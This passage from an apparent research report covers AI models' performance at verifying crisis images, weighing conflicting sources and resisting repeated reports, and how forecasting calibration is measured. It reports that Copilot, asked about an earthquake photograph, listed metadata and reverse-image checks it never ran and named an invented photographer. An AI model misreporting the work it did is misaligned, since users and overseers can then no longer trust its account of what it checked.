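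The absence of such data proves little because most cameras don't add it, many platforms remove it from uploaded files, and screenshots don't keep it. Suppose that 3% of genuine eyewitness videos still have valid signed data when an assistant finds them, and that no fakes do. Missing data then has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, which would lower the probability that a video is genuine from 0.50 to only 0.49.

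Often the quickest way to expose a fake is to check whether the event happened, which doesn't require analysing the picture. In May 2023, a synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a brief dip in the stock market. Columbia Journalism Review recounts that two widely followed accounts that had shared the story deleted their posts after the local fire department denied it.

### How well AI models do these tasks

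In June 2025, Bellingcat tested how well 20 language models could geolocate 25 of its staff's own holiday photographs, taken in cities and remote countryside on every continent. It compared their answers with those of Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and the other models did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

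Two months later Bellingcat repeated the trial with 24 models and the 20 unpublished photographs. It scored each answer from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (an accurate and specific location). GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode did best. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the older OpenAI model that had won in June. One photograph showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel by the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most older models recognised the country, but many chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. Two versions of GPT-5 chose France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

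Twenty photographs are too few to rank models with much confidence, and holiday pictures are probably easier than shaky footage of smoke and rubble. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they did better on pictures taken in wealthy regions, in cities and near landmarks, but many crises happen far from all three.

The Tow Center's test, described in *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, was closer to news work. In August 2025, its researchers showed seven chatbots ten pictures of news events taken by professional photojournalists. They asked whether each picture was real and what its location, date and source were. Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, had the location, date and photographer all correct. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter. These results don't contradict Bellingcat's, because Bellingcat used a much looser standard that gave partial credit and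 asked only about the place.

The chatbots mostly described a picture in words and then searched for the description, which is a poor way to find a particular photograph. One matched a picture of a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco to one of a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. Grok mistook a picture of the 2024 Valencia floods for one of Venice, apparently because someone in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. GPT-5 did better, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search.

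Every chatbot also called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that it had found no copy in reputable news outlets, although news organisations had published it. Treating a failed search as evidence that no copy exists is a common mistake, and in a war it could lead users to dismiss proof of deaths.

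Copilot gave the worst answer. Asked about a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake, it listed a metadata check, three reverse image searches and a search of copyright records, none of which it had carried out. It concluded that the photograph showed Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow and was taken by "John Smith". An assistant should describe only the checks it has run, and the software around it should log those checks so that users can confirm them.

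The chatbots in the Tow Center's test were better at places than at dates. Peterka and Bohacek similarly got promising first results for place but weaker ones for date when they asked six language models whether a picture's place and date of origin fitted the news article it accompanied. The weakness on dates is serious because recycled footage often comes from the right country but the wrong year.

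Companies have since released several generations of stronger models, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But better models would still need a working image search, and they could not work out when a picture was taken if nothing in it depends on the date.

### The depot video

In the depot case, the assistant has a short video of a streak of light and a fireball, from an account with no history. It can start with *authenticity*, though the missing signed data means little. It is more useful to check whether the fireball lights up the cranes and the water at the same moment, and whether the sound arrives after the flash, as it should. A video of the same scene from another angle, filmed by someone else, would be much better evidence.

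To check where the video was filmed, the assistant can compare the cranes and tanks in it with satellite pictures of the harbour. The sound provides a separate check. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if the bang follows the flash by six seconds, the camera was about two kilometres from the explosion. That distance should agree with the position worked out from the cranes.

Nobody can use the sun's shadows to date a video that appears to show a depot burning at two in the morning. But if the tanks match the depot's and the depot has never burned before, the video was filmed during tonight's fire. The assistant should still search for earlier copies, in case someone has added a streak of light from older footage.

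The identity of the streak is much less certain. It could be an incoming missile, a drone or an interceptor fired by the country's own air defences. Its direction and speed may help identify it. An interceptor starts by climbing. If the streak passes behind a crane, it was farther away than the crane, so the assistant can calculate a minimum speed. If that speed is several hundred metres a second, the object is not a propeller-driven drone.

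Even if the streak was a missile, the cause of the fireball remains open, because the missile could have missed just before an accident or an unrelated attack on the ground. That would be quite a coincidence, so a streak that ends exactly where the fireball begins would be good evidence that the missile caused it.

Suppose the assistant gives these probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier answers were yes:

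| Question | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | A camera recorded it and nobody has altered it | 0.95 |
| Place | The camera was at the harbour | 0.95 |
| Time | It recorded tonight's explosion | 0.90 |
| Content | The streak is an incoming missile | 0.50 |
| Cause | That missile caused the explosion | 0.80 |

Multiplying these together gives a probability of about 0.32 that the video shows a missile causing the explosion, although the first three answers are nearly certain. The probability that a missile caused the explosion is a separate quantity, because a missile could have caused it even if the video is fake. To estimate that second probability, the assistant has to check whether the three news sites took their story from this video, then combine the video with the other reports.

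## How language models weigh sources and repeated reports

In the depot case, the assistant has a ministry's denial, three news reports that may share one origin and a video from an unknown account. It will favour some of these even without instructions on how to weigh them, because language models develop preferences among sources in training. Researchers study these preferences by giving a model conflicting documents and changing only who makes a claim or how many times it appears.

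### Which sources models prefer

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented subjects such as people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair disagreed on one fact, such as someone's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two answers. Both were equally plausible, and no model could know the right one from its training.

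The researchers first recorded the probability that the model gave each answer when neither table had a source, then added sources and measured how far the probability moved. If an answer's probability rises from 50% to 65% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the alternative, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. They showed each pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first table could not produce a preference.

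The models ranked the sources similarly, with government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last. There was little difference between named people and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

This ranking is sensible for the questions in the test, where a civil registry might disagree with a stranger about someone's nationality, but it is a poor guide to who fired on whom. In the depot case, it would put the defence ministry first, although the ministry has a stake in the answer, and the hospital employee near the bottom, although the employee may have seen the bodies arrive. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they do not recommend the ranking and say that no single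 order suits every context.

The models also rarely declined to choose. Nothing in the tables showed which answer was right, so "Can't be answered" was the best choice when the researchers offered it. Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10% when the tables had no sources, and adding sources made little difference to most models. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability, 59% without sources and 46% with them. All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025, most are small, and the test didn't let them reason before answering.

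Models are worse at telling real news outlets apart than at telling kinds of source apart. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news outlet had given a certain figure and asked again. A careful reader would shift their answer further towards a figure from a reliable outlet, but the size of the models' shifts had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true figures and resisting false ones, but no better at favouring reliable outlets.

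These results are consistent if models can tell a government agency from a stranger but can barely tell a careful newspaper from a careless one. Both studies also found that models favour popular sources. This is worrying in a crisis, when the person with direct knowledge may be a local reporter with few followers.

### When copies count as confirmation

Repetition reverses the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government table against a conflicting one from a social media account, then showed the account's table twice. All 13 models switched to favouring the account, with an average shift of 30 points, even though the repeat added no new source. When two different accounts gave identical tables, the shift was 34 points. But when the researchers named both accounts above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table. The models therefore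 seem to respond much more to how often the text appears than to how many sources support it.

A web search often returns repeated text. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection it came from, including the matches for many articles. With help from an AI assistant, the researchers labelled 150 of the matching pairs. In 52 pairs, both outlets ran the same agency story. In 40, the outlets had the same owner, and another 22 carried syndicated material. A further 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages, but removing such text left the overall share almost unchanged.

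They then tested whether four models would treat copies as confirmation. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small open-weight models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are commercial models from 2025. Each model read one or more short reports of a claim and answered true or false. The next table shows how often the models accepted 80 false claims about invented people:

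| Evidence | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

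Three copies of a report should be no more persuasive than one, but they raised phi4's acceptance rate from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after a single report, so copies could barely raise its rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant, but it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. This is also a weakness, because a language model can reword a story in seconds.

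These models had to answer true or false, even though a single report about a stranger is too little to judge by. When the researchers allowed "unsure", phi4 chose it for 68% of the false claims after one report but only 4% after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 89% to 41%. Copies therefore turned doubt into belief even when the models could answer "unsure".

The note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The two small models ignored it. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim, but it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. If it had counted the copies as one source, it would have accepted about as many claims as it did after one report, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false. When it could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is much better. An assistant that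 tells its model about shared origins should therefore also let the model withhold judgement.

### Showing the model one report from each chain

Because the small models ignored the note, Metales and colleagues also tried removing the copies. Software links reports that appear to copy one another into a *chain*, and the model receives only the earliest report in each chain. They first tested this in a simulation of a model that keeps learning from the news, while a second model judges which claims the first should learn. Liars published each false claim once and then copied it ten times. Across the four judges, removing copies cut the share of copied lies accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points and the share of true claims accepted by at most about 4 points.

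The remedy depends on finding the copies. Comparing the text directly caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced. The software therefore also checks how many of the names, numbers and quotations in the later article are new. Independent reports usually add new people, places or figures, while rewrites mostly keep the original ones. If fewer than 40% of these details are new, the software treats the article as a copy. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

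They then ran both tests on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. The next table shows the share of claims that two of the judges accepted:

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies spread by copying | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies spread by rewriting | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies spread by rewriting with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
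| Lies from two coordinated sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The gains are large, but the first row overstates the method's benefit because the researchers had used the same text comparison to choose those articles. The share of true claims lost depends on which model judges them. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, nearly a third of its earlier level, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true claims.

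The method fails completely when two sources agree on a lie and each writes its own version, because there are no copies to remove and the judge sees two apparently independent reports. In a crisis, the sources could be two offices of the same government. Metales and colleagues suggest looking for outside signs of a connection, such as common ownership, publication times and shared errors.

A single missed copy can also make the method fail, because the copy then looks like a second source. If the software catches each of ten copies 92% of the time, and its misses are unrelated, the chance that it misses at least one is 57%. The misses in rewritten stories tended to fall on the same few articles, so the method worked better than this calculation suggests.

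The test of names and numbers has two other weaknesses for breaking news. It recognised only 17% of ordinary articles in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details. It also doesn't distinguish confirmations from denials. "The minister confirmed the strike" and "the minister denied the strike" contain the same names, so the software could add a denial to the chain of reports it contradicts. An assistant should use the chains to count sources, but still read the later articles for denials, corrections and new witnesses.

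### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

A model may identify a source as unreliable and still repeat its claims. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, imitating sources that ranged from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and labelled each with a matching web address. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy documents.

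In the first task, the only document with an answer was untrustworthy, so the correct response was "I don't know." OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 repeated the document's answer at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but still repeated 71% of the answers from fan fiction and 37% of those from text in the style of 4chan, an anonymous forum.

Models did much better in the second task, where a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. o3 was wrong in at most 8% of cases for 11 of the 12 pairs of sources, while GPT-4o's error rates ranged from 10% to 34%. So the models could tell the documents apart, but they failed when they had only the unreliable one, as is common in the first hour of a crisis.

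The third task was to write a summary from one reliable and one unreliable document. Details from the unreliable document appeared in 41–87% of o3's summaries, depending on the pair of sources. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included the statement that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary then named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. AI research assistants mostly write summaries, so the good scores on the second task may be misleading. All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

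Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested several newer models, including GPT-6 Sol. In their scenarios, two sources disagreed, and one had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports while the other had been right in 4 of 8. They asked the models which source had the better record and, separately, which claim the evidence supported. They then swapped the records to see how much the models' choices changed. In another test, they varied whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one.

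| Model | Correctly identified the better record | Change when the records were swapped | Change when the reports had separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

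All six models could identify which source had the better record, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B barely used that information. Zhang and colleagues measure only what influences a model, so they do not call any choice correct. But on a question with two possible answers, a source that is right half the time adds no information, so the other source's claim has a probability of about 7/8. A model that must pick one claim should therefore follow the better source every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. If it could state a probability, it should give about 88% rather than 100%.

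GPT-6 Sol's 1 point in the last column may reflect the design of that test rather than a serious weakness. In another comparison, two speakers passed on either the same observation or two separate ones. GPT-6 Sol's answers differed by 42 points between the two cases, and GPT-5.4's by 75. So the newest models can respond to independent evidence, though not in every arrangement. The scenarios stated each source's record and where each report came from. On the web, an assistant has to find these out for itself, which is usually the harder part.

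An outlet's name can also outweigh what its article says. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed screenshots of news articles to seven vision-language models, which read images as well as text, and changed only the newspaper's name at the top. They also wrote a well-sourced version of each article, with named sources and public records, and a poor one with anonymous sources and sensational language. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the outlet's name affected the credibility judgement about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. The model judged a poor article credible under a respected name, but not a well-sourced one under a tabloid's name. The outlet outweighed the content in five of the seven models.

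However, the researchers asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" That question is about the outlet, and one poor article is weak evidence against a newspaper with a long record, so some of what they call an override is reasonable. The result is more worrying if an assistant uses such a judgement to decide whether to believe a particular story. The models are also small, with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

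### Telling the user that sources disagree

When the evidence doesn't settle a question, a good answer reports the disagreement. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models do this. It uses a language model to split an answer into separate claims, then checks each claim against every document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. In the depot case, "A missile hit the depot" would be conflicted, but "News sites report a missile strike, which the ministry denies" would not, because each document supports part of it.

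In one study, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B wrote three-paragraph reports from sets of conflicting documents, with 100 reports for each combination of model and instructions. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were conflicted. A brief instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered this by only one or two points. Detailed rules about attributing information and noting conflicts did no better, and Qwen3-32B's score got worse.

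The scoring method may partly explain these figures. If one sentence of an answer reads "the news sites report a missile" and the next reads "the ministry reports an accident", the method can split these into two claims and mark both as conflicted, even though the reader can see the disagreement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their figures are therefore weak evidence that the instructions failed.

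Telling a model about the conflicts it had missed and asking it to answer again worked better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a general instruction to pay attention to the evidence raised it to only 86.8%. Among the questions with conflicting documents, the second attempt corrected 74% of the wrong answers and changed about 3% of the right ones to wrong.

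One of the correct answers that became wrong in the tests was about chewing gum in Singapore. The model first answered that only importing and selling it is illegal, but changed its answer because several pages listed chewing it as illegal too. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so it can reveal a disagreement but can't help a model decide which side is right.

### Instructions and training

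Asking a model to be careful about sources takes little effort, but the results are mixed. Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess each source's credibility and not to let "simple repetition" influence them. This reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The models in the SMeL Test also received a warning, but mostly ignored it when the only source was a bad one. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. The correlation between reliability and the change in the answer rose from 0.03 to 0.09, which is still very low.

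Part of the trouble was that the models' ratings were only moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with a composite of several organisations' ratings. The models also did not fully follow their own ratings, which correlated at 0.46 with the change in their answers.

More specific instructions seem to work better. Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models, restating the facts about each source just before the question. In Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26, and adding a rule about how to weigh the evidence raised it to 64. The newer Qwen3.6-27B reached 65 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed, so a company would have to test such a rule on the model it uses.

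For the depot, a specific instruction might list each report with its origin and what its author could have seen, then require the model to count reports that share an origin as one. It would also need a rule for when only a poor source is available, since models did worst in that situation.

Further training, or *fine-tuning*, can reduce the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models they tested, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources. The training examples used newspapers and named individuals, but the result carried over to government agencies and social media accounts. Real copies are messier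 than the exact repetitions in neat tables used in the test.

This training also preserves the model's original preferences, good or bad. A model that wrongly ranks the defence ministry above a witness would keep doing so, and would be less likely to change its answer when other witnesses came forward. The researchers trained the model to ignore repeated text but did not test whether it still responded properly to new, independent reports.

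### Background checks and hidden names

Journalists look up an unfamiliar outlet's owner, funding and past errors before relying on it. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) collected 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets so that a language model could write these background checks. They compared the model's checks with those by Media Bias/Fact Check, an American organisation that rates news outlets.

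The models recovered only 25–30% of the facts in the reference checks, even with the documents, and contradicted about 5–10% of them. The documents improved recall by about three points at most. The researchers tested mainly older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3, so current models might do better, but they can't report facts that nobody has published. Two of the researchers rated a sample of the checks by hand, and for 71% of the local news outlets in the sample, the check scored no more than 1 out of 3 for informativeness. Nichols and colleagues measured the quality of the checks but did not test whether access to them improves an assistant's answers.

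A background check is still more useful than a score because it can give a reason to doubt a source on a particular story. If the company that runs the harbour owned an outlet, that would be a good reason to doubt the outlet's account of the explosion, but not its report on a football match.

The opposite approach is to hide the outlet's name so that the model judges only the article. Liao and Cao kept the names in their main comparison but told the model to ignore the outlet and judge by the evidence, which cut the override by 89%. This shows that the model could use the content when asked, but not that ignoring the outlet makes a model's judgements more accurate.

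In a crisis, hiding sources' names would often do harm. If a model isn't told that a denial comes from the defence ministry, it can't allow for the ministry's interest in the matter. Names also help models detect copies. When Metales and colleagues put the names of Reuters, the AP and the BBC on three identical reports, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to 50%. The models may have treated identical text from three rival organisations as suspicious. It might be better for a model to assess an article's evidence without the name first and then reconsider with the name restored, although none of these studies tested that.

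### The objection to fixed ratings

A company could also give its assistant a fixed reliability rating for each outlet. One objection is that the ratings would import the biases of the people who made them. Media Bias/Fact Check appears in several of these studies. *WildSEEK* (2026) uses it to score the sources that chatbots find, but warns that it is limited to Western outlets and should not be used for evaluations in other languages. Liao and Cao also call its ratings contested. An assistant that relied on them during a war in the Middle East would have ratings for the foreign press but often none for the outlets with reporters nearby.

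Ashkinaze and colleagues, who used an existing composite score, note that different rating organisations broadly agree about the outlets they have all rated. This makes it less likely that the ratings merely reflect one organisation's politics. But the raters may share blind spots, and their agreement is no evidence about outlets that none of them has covered.

An assistant without ratings would still favor some sources over others. It would rely on what it absorbed in training, where popularity seems to count for more than reliability. A published rating has the advantage that people can inspect, dispute and correct it.

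The objection is much stronger for local witnesses. A harbour worker posting for the first time has no rating, and neither does a neighbourhood news page. Software that treats a missing rating as a low one makes the same mistake as an officer who reads an F in the Admiralty Code (reliability cannot be judged) as an E (unreliable).

Ratings therefore seem useful as a starting point for established outlets, as long as evidence about the particular report can override them. If the harbour worker's photograph shows the depot from a spot the assistant can find on a map, that is better evidence than any rating.

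## How calibration is measured, and how well human forecasters achieve it

If an assistant gives the depot missile a 70% chance and there was no missile, the assistant may have judged badly or been unlucky. One outcome can't show which, but several hundred probabilities and their outcomes can. Researchers have collected such records for intelligence analysts and many volunteers, mostly from predictions about world politics.

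### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. Forecasters are perfectly calibrated if 80% of the claims they rate as 80% likely prove true, and likewise for every other probability they use. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that prove true than to those that prove false.

Forecasters can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Suppose that 40 of 100 claims are true. Someone who gives every claim a 40% probability is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and is no help in deciding which claims to believe. Someone who gives 60% to each true claim and 40% to each false one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because all the claims given 60% are true and none of those given 40% are.

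Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than a failure to tell true claims from false ones. Anyone who notices the second forecaster's pattern can read 60% as "true" and 40% as "false". But 100 identical answers don't separate the true claims from the false ones, so the only remedy is to go back to the evidence.

A *calibration curve* plots the share of claims that proved true against the probability the forecaster gave them. Perfect calibration produces a diagonal line. If a forecaster is overconfident, claims given 90% might prove true 70% of the time and claims given 10% might prove true 30% of the time, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal. Underconfidence makes it steeper.

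### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten claims an 80% probability, and six prove true. Each true claim adds 0.2², or 0.04, and each false one adds 0.8², or 0.64. The average is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64)/10 = 0.28. Saying 60% for every claim would have scored 0.24. Even saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the forecaster's 0.28 because lower scores are better.

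If a claim's true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Forecasters can't change the second part, and the first part is zero only when f equals p. They therefore get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

In the depot case, treating the three news reports as independent gave a probability of 0.94, while allowing a single 50% chance that the later two were copies gave 0.57. These estimates score 0.004 and 0.18 if there was a missile, and 0.88 and 0.32 if there wasn't. The 0.94 estimate has the better expected score only if the true probability is above about 0.75, the midpoint of the two estimates.

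The Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

- **Uncertainty** is o(1 − o), where o is the share of all the claims that proved true. It depends on the questions, not the forecaster, and is highest when half the claims are true.
- **Resolution** measures discrimination. Group the claims by the probability given, find the share that proved true in each group, and square its difference from o. Resolution is the average of these squares, weighted by the number of claims in each group.
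- **Calibration error** uses the same groups, but squares the difference between the probability given and the share that proved true.

The next table applies this to 100 claims, 40 of them true:

| Probabilities given | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for every claim | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 60% for each true claim, 40% for each false one | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
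| 80% for 50 claims (30 true), 20% for the other 50 (10 true) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Calibration measured on a small sample can be misleading. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent claims 80% each, six or fewer will prove true about 12% of the time. Claims about one crisis are also linked. If no missile hit the depot, "a missile caused the explosion" and "the neighbouring country fired it" are both false, so an assistant that rated both likely has made only one mistake.

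Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, note that a good Brier score is much easier to get for predicting the weather in Phoenix, where it varies little, than in St. Louis. They also object that the score penalizes overestimating and underestimating an event's probability equally. In the Hawaiian tsunami alert, wrongly telling people they were safe could have led to deaths, a much worse outcome than keeping them away from the coast for an evening unnecessarily.

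### Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten in internal versions of their reports, but these numbers were left out of the finished reports. One forecast was a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts later judged whether each event had happened.

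The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074. Forecasting the base rate for every event would have scored 0.240, so the analysts eliminated more than two-thirds of that error. Resolution was 0.182 and calibration error only 0.016. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by raising the odds of each forecast to the power of 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92% and 60% into about 71%. They then rounded each result to the nearest value on the analysts' scale. Together, these two steps reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and outcomes from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

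The correction would probably help less with new forecasts, because the researchers chose 2.2 to fit this set. It also turned every 90% into 100%, which allows no chance of a surprise. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy it without studying their own forecasts first. For the overconfident forecaster with ten claims, the correction would turn 80% into about 95% and worsen the score from 0.28 to 0.37.

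Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were so cautious because they expected to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. The analysts were more underconfident on important questions, which fits this explanation. A manager reviewed each forecast, and other experts often commented on drafts, so the results describe an organisation's checked work rather than one person's first impression.

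Tetlock and Mellers suspect that the questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, and 96% concerned events less than a year away. Mandel and Barnes had found *more* underconfidence on the harder questions, which is evidence that easy questions didn't cause the underconfidence. But the experts rated difficulty after the outcomes were known, and Tetlock and Mellers reasonably ask what the "harder" questions were harder than.

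The study also left out the roughly 16% of forecasts that had no number, because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", and about 20% of the rest, which had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes tested the effect of these omissions by making neutral assumptions about the missing values, and the score stayed below 0.10. In later work on Canadian forecasts, coders also found 1,609 that they could not score. Still, few organisations have comparable figures. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, review about a decade of the Canadian research and note that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy.

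### American reports and a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared 41 American intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies. Participants traded shares in possible events using points instead of money, and the price served as the group's probability. The researchers turned 99 forecasts from the reports into questions for the market.

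The reports expressed likelihood in words rather than numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. Two or more analysts read the report for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points. Two policymakers could therefore have read the same report and disagreed about whether it called an event likely or unlikely.

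On average, the market's probabilities were 30 points away from the outcome, and the readers' estimates of what the reports meant were 42 points away. Neither was well calibrated:

| Probability given | Events (reports) | Share that happened | Events (market) | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
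| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

These figures imply that about 18 of the 99 events happened. Assigning every event a probability of 18% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.15, compared with 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the reports as the readers understood them. Nobody knew that base rate in advance, but the comparison suggests that both sets of forecasts gave too little weight to how rarely the developments discussed in such reports occur.

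*Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019), the source of the two scores, disputes the study's conclusion. The readers had given their own probabilities before reading each report, and Mandel argues that these influenced how they interpreted the report. Their initial probabilities and their interpretations had a correlation of 0.52. The initial forecasts scored 0.194, almost the same as the market, although each reader had worked alone.

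Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary*, reply that two forecasts of the same events should be correlated. If you guess Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copy a weather site's forecast, the two lists will agree closely because summer is warmer than winter. To allow for this, they compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' opinions and found an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the reader's own opinions. They estimate that bias accounts for about 12% of the variation in the interpretations. They also argue that a report's accuracy should depend on how readers understand it, regardless of what its writers meant.

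The reply addresses the point about correlation fairly well, but it doesn't explain why people working alone matched the market. The study is therefore weak evidence for the wisdom of crowds. It is better evidence that forecasts in words are easy to misread, though we can't determine from it how much of the reports' error came from the wording and how much from the underlying judgements.

The reports were still useful. In 37 cases, a reader revised their own probability in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and in 32 of these the new probability was more accurate. These readers seem to have learned from the analysis while rejecting its conclusion, which is a good reason for an assistant to give its evidence along with its probability.

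### What improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project tested ways of improving forecasts in a tournament that began in 2011, sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts, which 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave a random subset an hour of training on subjects such as base rates, common biases and extrapolating from trends.

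Untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.189, while trained people working in groups averaged 0.136. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters", and their average was 0.093. Some of them must have been lucky in the year they were named, but as a group they generally stayed ahead in later years, so luck can't fully explain their scores.

Teams did about 10% better than individuals, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. Forecasters were well calibrated even without training or teamwork, with average overconfidence of about 3 percentage points. Training and teamwork together reduced this to about 1 point.

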